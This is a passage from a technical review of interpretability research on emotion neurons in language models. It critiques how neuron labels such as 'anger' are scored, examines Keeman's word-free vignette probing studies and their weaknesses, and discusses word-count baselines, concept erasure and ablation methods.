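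High scores are less impressive because of how the test texts are chosen. Most neurons are active so rarely that a random sample might contain no activity, so the researchers also used "top-and-random" scoring, in which half the texts strongly activate the neuron and half are random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows that this scoring can hide the fact that a label is too broad. Its example is a neuron for "2000" labelled "2000 and 2001", but the same argument applies to a neuron that detects only the word "furious" and is labelled "anger".

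Suppose the five texts that activate this neuron most strongly, all of which contain "furious", are all angry. The label "anger" predicts them correctly. It is wrong only for angry texts without the word. If these make up 1.8% of the collection, the probability that five random texts include none of them is $0.982^5 \approx 0.91$. So about nine times out of ten, nothing in the test contradicts the label, and its score can be nearly perfect.

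### A stricter test

Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. To test whether each neuron is active where its explanation predicts, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered it. In a manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

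Let $E$ be the test strings that the explanation covers and $F$ the test strings on which the neuron is active. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|F|}$$

Precision averaged 0.64, meaning that a neuron was inactive on about a third of the strings its explanation covered. Recall averaged 0.50, meaning that the explanation did not cover half of the strings on which the neuron was active. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but inactive on "Thursday", and it was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons. However, these results are only for the best 0.6% of the whole set of explanations.

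Higher simulation scores did not predict higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), but the simulation scores in this group ranged only from 0.8 to 1, which makes a correlation hard to detect. On most tasks in a separate causal test, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random.

Huang and colleagues also question whether ordinary language is precise enough for labels. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "words related to anger" might or might not cover "slammed", "lawsuit" or "sorry", so the neuron's error rate depends on which of these words the tester counts as related to anger.

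### How often an active neuron is right

Suppose an anger neuron is active on 90% of angry texts and 5% of other texts. This sounds like a good detector. Now suppose that 2% of the texts in a corpus are angry. Out of 10,000 texts, 200 are angry and the neuron is active on 180 of them. It is also active on 490 of the other 9,800. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{angry} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} = \frac{180}{670} \approx 27\%$$

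The neuron is active on 90% of angry text, but only 27% of the text that activates it is angry. Huang and colleagues call the 90% the precision of the label "anger" and the 27% its recall, because they measure how well the label predicts the neuron's activity. If we instead treat the neuron as a detector of anger, 27% is the precision and 90% is the recall.

The percentage depends heavily on the corpus:

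| Angry texts in the corpus | Active and angry, per 10,000 | Active but not angry, per 10,000 | Angry when active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| One in six | 1,500 | 417 | 78% |
| Half | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

In datasets for emotion neurons, about one text in six tends to be angry, or one in two if the researcher compares angry texts with neutral ones. An "anger" label therefore looks much more accurate on these datasets than it would on ordinary text, where anger is rarer. If only 2% of texts are angry, the neuron can be active on no more than about 0.2% of the other texts for 90% of the texts that activate it to be angry.

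The ten texts with the strongest activations would not show this. They are only ten of the 670 texts that activate the neuron, and if angry texts activate it most strongly, all ten will be angry.

A figure of 27% is more than 13 times the 2% that random guessing would achieve, so it doesn't refute the label. Whether the label is right depends on what the 490 mistakes have in common, so someone has to read a random sample of the active texts, including those with weak activations. If the mistakes are scattered over recipes, football scores and weather reports, the neuron may be a noisy anger detector or may respond to several unrelated things. If most of them are complaints and expressions of disgust, "unpleasantness" is a better label. If most of them contain the word "angry" in a dictionary or a crossword, the neuron probably detects the word itself.

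### Scores that cannot detect a bad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring a neuron's label. A useful score should fall when a correct label is made worse, so they made correct labels worse in two ways. The missing labels test makes a label too narrow by removing it from a random half of the inputs that had it. The extra labels test makes it too broad by adding it to as many new inputs as already had it. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) passed both tests.

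A word detector with the label "anger" has a label that is too broad. Suppose 200 of 10,000 texts are angry, 100 of these contain "furious", and the neuron is active on exactly those 100. Here is how four scores change when the label goes from "furious" to "anger":

| Score | Label "furious" | Label "anger" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.995 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.50 |

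AUC is the probability that the label fits a random active text better than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. It hardly changes here because 9,800 of the 9,900 inactive texts aren't angry, so the label "anger" is correct for them. Oikarinen and colleagues found that rare concepts caused most such failures. When a concept occurred in more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall passed the extra labels test. Correlation also failed that test with top-and-random sampling, as Bills and colleagues often used it.

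A label can also be too narrow, as when a neuron that responds to any negative emotion is labelled "anger". In a common test, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the label passes if the neuron is more active on them than on unrelated texts. The "anger" label would pass, because the neuron is active on every angry text. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that tests that rely on generated text tend to favour labels that are too narrow.

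### Neuron descriptions since 2024

Automatic descriptions have become much cheaper to produce. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they published the results. They report that these descriptions match a human expert's on automated measures. Lee and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues searched the same model, so anyone with the positions of the neurons they found can look up independent descriptions of them.

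Researchers have also started using several scores together. *FADE* (2025) combines four, and finds that relying on one, such as simulation, often gives incomplete or misleading descriptions. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains how its own version of the four works:

- Clarity: text written to fit the description should activate the neuron.
- Responsiveness: texts that fit the description better should have stronger activations.
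- Purity: the description should separate active texts from inactive ones.
- Faithfulness: amplifying or ablating the neuron should change what the model writes in the way the description suggests.

Simulation scores can change with the choice of example texts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. In the small model Pythia-160M, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation in scores. The ten best-scoring features from one random draw of texts overlapped with the ten best from another about as little as expected by chance. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so reporting only averages would hide the problem. The study did not test neurons, but the scoring procedure is the same, so a single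 high score for a neuron labeled "anger" deserves little confidence.

The comparison texts are also often too easy. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such descriptions, describes a scoring method in which a model must distinguish real activations from randomly highlighted tokens in texts that do not activate the feature. The label "anger" would do well on this test for a neuron that detects the word "furious", since random tokens seldom relate to either. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has a judge compare two descriptions on a strongly activating text, and tells it not to penalise a description for covering extra themes. This makes sense if neurons have several meanings, but it favours labels that are too broad.

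Many neurons seem to have several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) therefore splits a neuron's strongest texts into groups and describes each one, though it still scores the descriptions by simulation. In *DUNE* (2026), a neuron in a small Gemma model got a description score of 0.93, even though it responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives statistical guarantees about how well a label will fit new inputs, and a procedure that returns a set of candidate labels rather than one. For an emotion neuron, a set containing both "anger" and "anger words" would reflect the uncertainty better than either label alone.

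### Five tests for an anger neuron

To choose between labels like these, a researcher needs texts on which they make different predictions. Here are five kinds, with the predictions for a neuron that responds to anger, to anger words, or to the situations that tend to provoke anger:

| Test | Example | Anger | Anger words | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I was not angry." | inactive | active | inactive |
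| Quoted word | "The answer to 4 across is 'irate'." | inactive | active | inactive |
| Sarcasm | "How thoughtful of you to use my toothbrush." | active | inactive | active |
| Another language | "Du hast meinen Brief geöffnet!" (You opened my letter!) | active | inactive | active |
| Flat telling | "My neighbour took my space, so I parked on the road." | inactive | inactive | active |

No single row distinguishes anger, the situation and anger words from one another. Only the flat telling separates anger from the situation, and any of the other rows separates anger from anger words. Each test needs many examples and a matched text for comparison, such as "I was angry" for the negated sentence, because a real neuron will rarely be just active or inactive.

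Word order matters when testing a label with negation, because the models in these studies read from left to right. In "Angry is not what I was", the neuron's activity at "Angry" can't reflect the "not" that comes later. A fairer test compares the neuron's activity at the full stop in "I was calm, and not angry." and "I was angry, and not calm.", since the two sentences use the same words and the model has read all of them by that point. An anger neuron should be clearly more active on the second sentence. A little activity on the first would not refute the label, because that sentence also mentions anger.

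A single neuron's activation can depend on negation. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes one neuron in GPT-2 small that is active on "hesitate" after a negation and another that is active on negative words after contractions of "not". *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) found units in an older sentiment classifier that respond mainly to negation, with occasional errors. Such neurons are easy to mislabel. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad for this feature, and "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

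For sarcasm, the closest evidence comes from *Emo-H2A* (2026), which uses a language model's internal activations to control a robot's face. It compared sarcastic and sincere sentences with the same positive word in the same position. The valence reading at that word was lower under sarcasm, by 0.22 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 0.16 in Llama-3.2-3B, so the activations there reflect more than the word itself. But the reading combines many neurons and measures valence, so it does not show that any single neuron would pass the test for anger.

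Translating a test sentence can distinguish a neuron for English anger words from a neuron for anger, but only if the model understands the other language. The German sentence in the table contains no emotion word. "Ich bin stinksauer" ("I am really angry") would be a weaker test, because a neuron that responds to words for anger in any language would also be active on it.

The flat telling is the hardest to interpret. A model might infer that the narrator is annoyed about the parking space, in which case some activation is correct. Human ratings of how angry each narrator seems can help, because researchers can then check whether the neuron's activation follows those ratings across tellings of the same event.

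It isn't clear that any emotion-neuron study has run these five tests. Zheng and colleagues describe emotion neurons as ones that respond selectively to specific emotions, but on ordinary data a neuron that only detects words also fits that description. Wang and colleagues come closest to the flat telling because they paired each event with all six emotions, but their instructions name the emotion. Keeman wrote in 2026 that nobody had run the controlled test. He supplied texts without emotion words, but tested them with probes and not on single neurons. Researchers could run a simpler version on the three models in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, because a speaker can say "You opened my letter" calmly or furiously without changing a word.

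## Test texts that convey an emotion without naming it

A detector of emotion words should not respond to a text that conveys an emotion without such words. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman used texts of this kind to test whole layers of language models. One describes a kitchen table laid for a couple, with one place unused and a small urn facing the woman's chair. Most readers would recognise grief in it.

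Keeman worries that the neurons Lee and colleagues found may respond to related words, or to sentence patterns common in emotional writing. For example, a neuron that responds to the pattern "I was so ... when" would not detect anger in a text without that pattern.

### The vignettes and the probes

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes, twelve for each of Plutchik's eight emotions, spread over three topics. The grief vignettes, for example, are about a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. He used no emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of anyone's inner state. He also wrote 96 neutral texts on the same topics. For comparison, he took 80 texts from crowd-enVENT that contain emotion words, ten for each emotion.

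Keeman ran these texts through six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The prompt contained two worked examples, which included emotion words, followed by a question about the emotion in the new text. He recorded the activations at the colon after "Answer", just before the model gives its label. He trained probes on every layer and tested them on texts left out of training.

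He scored the probes by AUROC, called AUC in the previous section. For emotional and neutral texts, it is the probability that the probe scores a random emotional text higher than a random neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. With eight emotions, researchers usually calculate AUROC for each emotion against the other seven and average the results.

The probes distinguished the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000 in every model. They reached this level between the third and sixth layers. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder without emotion words:

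| Model | Texts with emotion words | Vignettes | Trained on texts with words, tested on vignettes | Trained on vignettes, tested on texts with words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
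| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

Keeman compares the eight-way scores with a chance level of 12.5%, which applies to accuracy; for AUROC, chance is 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0.933 can also pick the right emotion less than 93% of the time. As a rough illustration, if the right emotion independently outscores each of the seven wrong ones 93.3% of the time, it outscores all seven only $0.933^7 \approx 62\%$ of the time.

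He concludes that the models have two mechanisms. One, which he calls affect reception, detects that something emotional is happening and doesn't need emotion words. The other, emotion categorization, works out which emotion it is and partly depends on emotion words. The scores alone don't show that there are two mechanisms. Choosing between two classes is easier than choosing between eight, so a single noisy mechanism could also score 1.00 on the two-class task and 0.95 on the eight-class task.

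The drop from 1.00 to 0.93–0.99 also doesn't measure only the effect of removing emotion words, because the two sets of texts differ in other ways. The crowd-enVENT texts came from many members of the public, and the ones Keeman quotes are in the first person. The vignettes are in the third person, average about 116 words, and all come from one psychologist. Any of these differences might make emotions harder or easier to tell apart.

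In all six models, probes trained on the vignettes and tested on the texts with emotion words did better than probes trained and tested in the opposite direction. Keeman takes this to mean that the vignettes give a purer emotion signal. But part of the asymmetry arises because the texts with emotion words are easier for any probe. Comparing each transfer score with that of a probe trained on the same kind of text as the test set corrects for this. In Llama-3-8B, the loss from transfer is then almost the same in both directions (0.053 and 0.061). A clear asymmetry remains in the two 1B models, with losses of 0.075 and 0.124 in the instruction-tuned version.

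The transfer result is still the best evidence in the paper. A probe trained on one psychologist's stories could rely on his writing habits, but those habits would hardly help with crowd-written accounts, where the probe scored 0.92–0.96.

### Patching one text into another

To test whether the models use this information, Keeman copied activations at the colon from one text into the model's run on another and looked at how its answer changed. He reports these success rates at the best layer:

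| Copied from → to | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with emotion words → another such text | 75.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Vignette → another vignette | 44.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Text with emotion words → vignette, same emotion | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Text with emotion words → vignette, different emotion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

He bases his claim that the two mechanisms are separate on the last row. When he copied activations from a rage text into a grief vignette, the patch always succeeded. He infers that the patch carried only a general signal that the content was emotional, and that the model then identified the vignette's own emotion.

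But Keeman defines success as a shift in the model's answer towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, a successful patch from a rage text into a grief text makes the model more inclined to answer "rage". This would show that the patch carries a specific emotion, the opposite of his conclusion. His interpretation makes sense only if success means that the model answers "grief". The model's answers would easily distinguish the two outcomes, but the published rates don't separate them.

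The choice of layer also makes his reading less likely for the larger models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best layer was the 26th of 32. By then, the vector at the colon probably contains most of the model's answer, so copying the vector into another run would copy the answer too. Only six layers remain in which the model could attend to the vignette again and replace that answer.

The samples are also small. The same-emotion rate of 87.5% comes from seven successes in eight pairs of texts, and the 100% rate for different emotions comes from 17 pairs. The apparent advantage of different emotions therefore rests on one failure in 25 pairs. If that failure had occurred at random, it would have fallen on a same-emotion pair 32% of the time.

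A better test would also copy activations from neutral texts. If the patch transfers a general emotional signal, any emotional source should help the model name the vignette's own emotion, and a neutral source should not.

### Knocking out layers

Keeman then zeroed the output of one attention part or one feed-forward part at a time, and called a part critical if the model's accuracy fell by more than 20%. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, only one of the 16 attention parts, the one in layer 9, was critical for the texts with emotion words, compared with 12 for the vignettes (12 in his table, 13 in his text). Zeroing the layer 9 part lowered accuracy by 52.5% on the texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the vignettes. Four feed-forward parts were critical for the texts with emotion words, and 14 for the vignettes.

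The larger models were much more robust. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had four critical feed-forward parts for each kind of text, and Gemma-2-9B-it had no critical parts. Replacing a part's output with noise instead of zeroing it gave the same pattern with higher counts of critical parts.

Keeman argues that emotion words provide a shortcut, and that without them the small model has to combine information from almost its whole depth. This is plausible, but the difficulty of the vignettes alone could produce the same result. If the model's confidence is lower on the vignettes, almost any damage will change its answers. One could check this by repeating the knockouts on an equally hard task unrelated to emotion, such as identifying which of eight topics a vignette is about.

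These knockouts are also very coarse. Each feed-forward part contains thousands of neurons, so a critical part may contain no emotion neurons.

### Results that point the other way

If a model organised texts mainly by emotion, grief vignettes and texts with the word "grief" should produce similar activations. Keeman measured this with a silhouette score, which compares each text's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

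In four of the six models, the texts grouped more by set than by emotion. In Gemma-2-9B-it, for example, the score was 0.133 for set and 0.038 for emotion. The texts grouped more by emotion in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.066 for set and 0.091 for emotion) and the base version of Gemma-2-9B (0.072 and 0.089). All these scores are low. The comparison is also somewhat biased against emotion, because there are eight emotion groups and only two sets, and with more groups, another group is more likely to be nearby.

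Keeman attributes the grouping by set to the presence or absence of emotion words, but the grouping could equally reflect the other differences between the sets, such as their authors and point of view.

A further analysis tested whether vignettes with the same emotion but different topics were more alike than vignettes with different emotions but related topics. Across six models and eight emotions, none of the 48 tests remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The lowest p-values, 0.004 and 0.006, were both for grief, and both rose to 0.144 after correction.

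Keeman points out that these tests had little power. With only four vignettes per emotion and topic, he estimates a 20–40% chance of detecting differences of the size he mostly saw, and he says about three times as many vignettes would be needed. The test was designed to exclude topic as an explanation and did not, but with so little power, the result doesn't show that the models fail to separate emotion from topic. A probe can also use a direction that has little influence on how similar two texts are overall.

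The eight-way probe scores could also reflect topic rather than emotion. If only the grief vignettes include stories about a death, a probe trained on some of those stories can classify the others by their topic. Training the probe on two topics per emotion and testing it on the third would prevent this.

### Whether keyword-spotting is "falsified"

Keeman says his findings falsify the hypothesis that emotion circuits only detect keywords. If "keywords" means explicit emotion words, the evidence against that hypothesis is strong. Almost none of the vignettes contained a word from his emotion lists, yet the probes still distinguished them from neutral texts in all six models. If these layers registered only emotion words, the study's weaknesses could not easily have produced that result.

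The claim also goes too far because Keeman trained new probes and did not test the neurons or circuits that earlier studies had reported. His probes would work just as well if the neurons that Lee and colleagues labelled "anger" responded only to "furious" and similar words, as long as the layer carried information about anger in many neurons.

It is also uncertain which emotions the vignettes convey. Keeman cites earlier vignettes by other psychologists, in which human readers identified the intended emotion more than 80% of the time. No panel of readers has rated his own vignettes, a limitation he acknowledges. A story about a falsified report might make some readers think of disgust instead of rage. The eight-way probes therefore measure agreement with the emotions Keeman intended.

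The worked examples in the prompt made little difference to the probe in the one model Keeman checked, but he kept them for the other experiments. At the colon, the models attended strongly to the examples' labels, "joy" and "sadness", for both kinds of text. His measurements there at least partly capture the model preparing a label, which may differ from how it represents an emotion while reading a story.

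Keeman carefully tested one rival explanation, that the probe might have learned to detect vividness, because the emotional vignettes are more vivid than their neutral counterparts. He wrote 24 vivid neutral texts about things like watchmaking, canal locks and tidal flats, similar to the emotional vignettes in length and sensory detail. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the only model he used for this test, the probe gave these texts an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional. It classified none of them as emotional, and the highest score was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat.

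The emotional vignettes averaged 0.999, but the probe had been trained on them, so the contrast with the vivid texts is somewhat inflated. Vividness still looks like a poor explanation for the scores. But the vivid texts contain no conflict between people and nothing at stake for anyone, so a probe that detects human conflict would pass this test too.

### A larger set with matched pairs

In *AIPsy-Affect*, published a month later, Keeman expanded the collection to 480 texts: 192 emotional vignettes, 192 matched neutral texts, 48 milder vignettes and 48 vivid neutral texts. The emotional vignettes include four for each combination of the eight emotions and six topics. The topics are financial betrayal, professional violation, medical or institutional failure, caring for someone, inheritance, and witnessing something in public.

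Because every emotion occurs with every topic, a neuron that responds to money trouble should respond to the financial vignettes for all eight emotions, which distinguishes it from a rage neuron. Researchers can also train a probe on five topics and test it on the sixth.

A vignette meant to convey rage may not contain "furious", "seething" or related words, or phrases such as "lost his temper". Keeman checked the texts against lists of emotion words and rewrote those that broke these rules.

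Each emotional vignette has a neutral version with the same people, objects and setting. In one rage vignette, a man has thrown his papers across the floor. His daughter's college fund is empty, and his brother, who had recently urged him to save more for her, has signed for six withdrawals, each small enough to escape notice. The man keeps reaching for the phone. In the neutral version, the papers are sorted on a table and the fund has grown. The brother only co-signed the original account, the six transactions are automatic deposits, and the man uses his phone to check a balance. The two versions are 82 and 81 words long.

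Comparing these two versions is much better than comparing an angry complaint with an encyclopedia entry, because a neuron that detects fathers, college funds or bank statements should respond equally to both versions. But the versions describe different situations, so their vocabulary also differs. Words like "thrown", "zero" and "withdrawal" occur only in the rage version, and "grown", "deposits" and "spreadsheet" only in the neutral one.

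The stories used by Anthropic and the events used by Wang and colleagues also avoided emotion words, so the matched neutral versions are a clearer advance than avoiding those words.

### What a word list still detects

Keeman checked the new texts with three existing tools, including VADER, which rates how positive or negative a text is mainly by combining the ratings of its words. If the emotional vignettes convey emotion only through the situations they describe, their VADER scores should not differ from those of their neutral versions. The scores differed significantly ($p = 1.8 \times 10^{-10}$).

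Keeman found no emotion labels among the words responsible, the 441 in these texts that VADER's list rates strongly. They included "death", "died", "wrong" and "approved", as well as "hand" and "block". VADER's scores also mismatched the emotions. The typical amazement vignette scored as negative, and the typical grief vignette as slightly positive. Keeman concludes, surely correctly, that the scores reflected the content of the stories.

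This matters more than he suggests. Dividing his test statistics by the number of possible pairs of texts, here $192 \times 192 = 36{,}864$, converts them to AUROC. For VADER, this gives $11{,}500.5 / 36{,}864 \approx 0.31$, so an emotional vignette scored as more negative than a random neutral text about 69% of the time. The same calculation gives only 63% for the crowd-enVENT texts, despite their emotion words. Positive emotion words raise the ratings and negative ones lower them, so they partly cancel, whereas even the vignettes about positive emotions tend to mention bad events.

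The second tool, the NRC Emotion Lexicon, assigns words to Plutchik's eight emotions. Emotion-related words were slightly less common in the emotional vignettes (6.0%) than in the neutral versions (7.1%), and the lexicon barely distinguished the eight emotions. So the emotional vignettes do seem to lack explicit emotion vocabulary.

The third tool was a small language model trained to classify emotions in Reddit comments. It gave the emotional vignettes a higher average probability of being emotional (0.44) than the neutral ones (0.24). But it labeled only 5.2% of the emotional vignettes with the right emotion, below the chance level of 14.3%, compared with 82.5% of the texts with emotion words. Its accuracy on the vignettes was apparently so low because it labeled many kinds of story "disgust" and probably also used the label "neutral" often.

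Having only seven labels for the eight emotions can't explain the classifier's failure, since the same labels sufficed for 82.5% of the other texts. A tool that seems to recognise emotions can therefore depend almost entirely on features that these vignettes lack, whether emotion words or the style of a Reddit comment. The classifier was hardly better than the word list even at the simpler task of separating emotional from neutral texts, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.69.

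### The baseline that would settle it

Keeman's probes were trained on the vignettes and the three tools were not, so the comparison favours the probes. A classifier trained on these stories can learn that "withdrawal" and "signature" are signs of trouble in them, but a fixed list can't.

The missing baseline is a simple classifier trained on the same vignettes as the probe, using only which words each vignette contains. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) states that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats a classifier trained on the text alone.

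Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, ran this baseline on other material. They took 4,000 short descriptions of emotional situations from a public dataset, covering ten emotions, and trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Some of the descriptions contain emotion words. These are their results on texts left out of training:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10.0% |
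| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Word-count classifier | 54.6% |
| Probe on the initial token vectors | 54.5% |
| Probe on the best layer | 63.6% |

The word counts achieved 83% of the best probe's advantage over chance, so only the remaining 9 percentage points are evidence that the model computes something about emotion beyond the words. The probe's gain over the word counts varied between emotions. For fury and gratitude, the probe beat them by 98.0% to 87.5%, but for "afraid" and "terrified" it did slightly worse.

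Results for other concepts vary just as much. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone detected toxic text and jailbreak attempts with an AUROC of 0.90–0.98, but for sentiment, a method that used model activations beat word counts by 13 points. We therefore can't guess how well word counts would do on Keeman's vignettes.

Keeman comes close to such a baseline when he examines his probe's scores for the vivid neutral texts at layer 0, the initial token vectors, and calls the probe at that depth a word counter. But he says he read the activations at the colon, whose initial vector is the same in every prompt. A probe there could not distinguish any two texts, so his layer-0 scores must come from a later stage or another position. His emotional-versus-neutral probe's success in early layers also doesn't rule out that it detects vocabulary. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality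 in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple probe can identify a vector's word best in the earliest layers.

For a fair comparison, both texts in each matched pair should be on the same side of the baseline's train/test split. If only the rage version of the college-fund story is in the training data, a word-count classifier will associate "college" and "brother" with emotion, and then do badly on the neutral version for that reason alone. The test texts should also come from a topic that is absent from training. With so few vignettes, many words occur only once, so it would help to also try averages of fixed word vectors, which are similar for related words such as "theft" and "stolen".

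If such a classifier scored 0.98 at telling emotional vignettes from neutral ones, the probe's 1.00 would be very weak evidence that the models do more than count words. If it scored 0.70, as VADER did, the models would have to be combining words in ways that a word count cannot. Keeman has released the texts, so running this test would take an afternoon.

### Erasing the words or editing the text

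Researchers can also try to remove the influence of emotion words from the activations. This is called concept erasure. In its simplest form, they find a direction $u$ of length 1 that predicts whether a text contains emotion words, and subtract it from every activation vector $x$:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

If a probe can still find anger in $x'$, the probe does not depend on the erased direction. To test a neuron the same way, one erases the direction from its input and checks whether it still responds to angry text.

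The main difficulty is that the directions for anger and for anger words are likely to overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, erasing the word direction shortens a unit anger direction to $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$, even if the model represents the two separately. Estimating $u$ from ordinary text makes the overlap look larger, so erasure still requires controlled texts. Erasure also removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may use information that such a probe misses. Finally, erasing any direction does some damage to the model, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of removing random directions, as Khan and colleagues did for sentiment.

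Counterfactual pairs change one feature of a text and leave the rest alone. Keeman's matched pairs do this only loosely, because many words change. The pair in an earlier section, in which rent rises by £5 or £500, is much stricter. Such pairs are hard to write in large numbers, and an edit can easily change something else, such as how surprising the text is.

Combining two edits makes it possible to estimate the effects of an emotion and an emotion word separately. Take both versions of the college-fund story, and add to each a remark that the last answer in the man's crossword was "furious". Suppose a neuron has these activations (the numbers are invented):

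| | No emotion word | With the crossword remark |
|---|---|---|
| The brother emptied the fund | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| The fund has grown | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Changing the story raises the activation by 1.1 whether or not the word is there, and adding the word raises it by 0.8 whichever story is used. This neuron responds to both, so neither "anger" nor "anger words" would be a complete label. The increase of 1.1 could still be a response to theft rather than to anger. To rule that out, the pattern would have to hold for other causes of anger.

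Pictures avoid the vocabulary problem. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared emotion directions from different kinds of material, including images. Within each model, the emotion accounted for 42–47% of the variation among these directions, so directions for the same emotion have a good deal in common across sources, but the source also matters. A photograph of an angry face has its own correlates, such as an open mouth.

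### From layers to single neurons

No published study seems to have tested individual neurons with texts like Keeman's. The closest is *Sparse autoencoder emotion analysis in Gemma 3 1B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that examined features from a sparse autoencoder. The model wrote two stories for each of twelve emotions, without naming the emotion or using synonyms. The neutral comparison was a single sentence, and with only two stories per emotion, a feature for something both stories happen to mention would look like an emotion feature.

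Keido Labs, Keeman's research group, was working on follow-ups in May 2026. It announced a version of Gemma with its "affect-recognition circuits" suppressed, which would at least let researchers test what the model does without them.

Matched pairs would work well for testing neurons. A researcher could count how many rage vignettes activate a neuron more than their neutral versions do. AIPsy-Affect has 24 matched pairs for rage, and the earlier collection had 12.

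The number of pairs matters because, as with the entropy scores, some neurons would get a perfect score by luck. If the differences were random, each neuron would have a $1/2^{12}$, or 1 in 4,096, chance of being more active on all 12 rage vignettes, so about 112 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would pass. With 24 pairs, the expected number falls to 0.03. If one tested only the 1,882 neurons that Lee and colleagues labelled "anger" in that model's instruction-tuned version, one could accept any neuron that got at least 22 of the 24 pairs right and still expect only about 0.03 to pass by chance.

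Neurons that passed would then need to be tested on texts that convey the other emotions, especially disgust, since so many of the anger neurons were also disgust neurons. A neuron that responds to any serious situation should pass for all eight emotions.

The college-fund story becomes upsetting gradually, so it isn't obvious which token to measure. In "I am furious", one would expect a reaction at "furious". Taking the highest activation is risky. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, the strongest activation of emotion vectors on ordinary documents fell on structural tokens, which carry no relevant meaning, 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for random directions. An average over the story, or the activation at its final full stop, would be safer.

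The colon after "Answer" would be a poor place to look for emotion neurons. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and Oliveira, 2026) reports sparse-autoencoder features, called naming-gates, that promote the words for an emotion. A neuron with the same role could be active at the colon because the model is about to write "anger", even though the story never uses the word. It would then pass a test on word-free texts despite being a neuron for an emotion word.

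## Switching neurons off and turning them up

A neuron could respond to every angry text in Keeman's collection and still have no influence on what the model does. To test whether it has any influence, researchers change its activation and observe the output. The text stays the same, so any difference in the output comes from that change.

If ablating a neuron makes a model worse at labelling anger, the neuron affects that labelling, which a correlation alone can't show. The result still doesn't establish what the neuron represents, since ablating a detector of the word "furious" can have the same effect.

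### What to put in a neuron's place

The result of an ablation can depend on which value replaces the neuron's activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares zero and mean ablation with several others. Resample ablation uses the neuron's value on another, randomly chosen text, while counterfactual ablation uses its value on a matched text. Optimal ablation uses a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

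Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these choices on one scale. If $a$ is the neuron's activation on the text, $a'$ its activation on a matched text of the opposite kind, and $v$ the value that replaces $a$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

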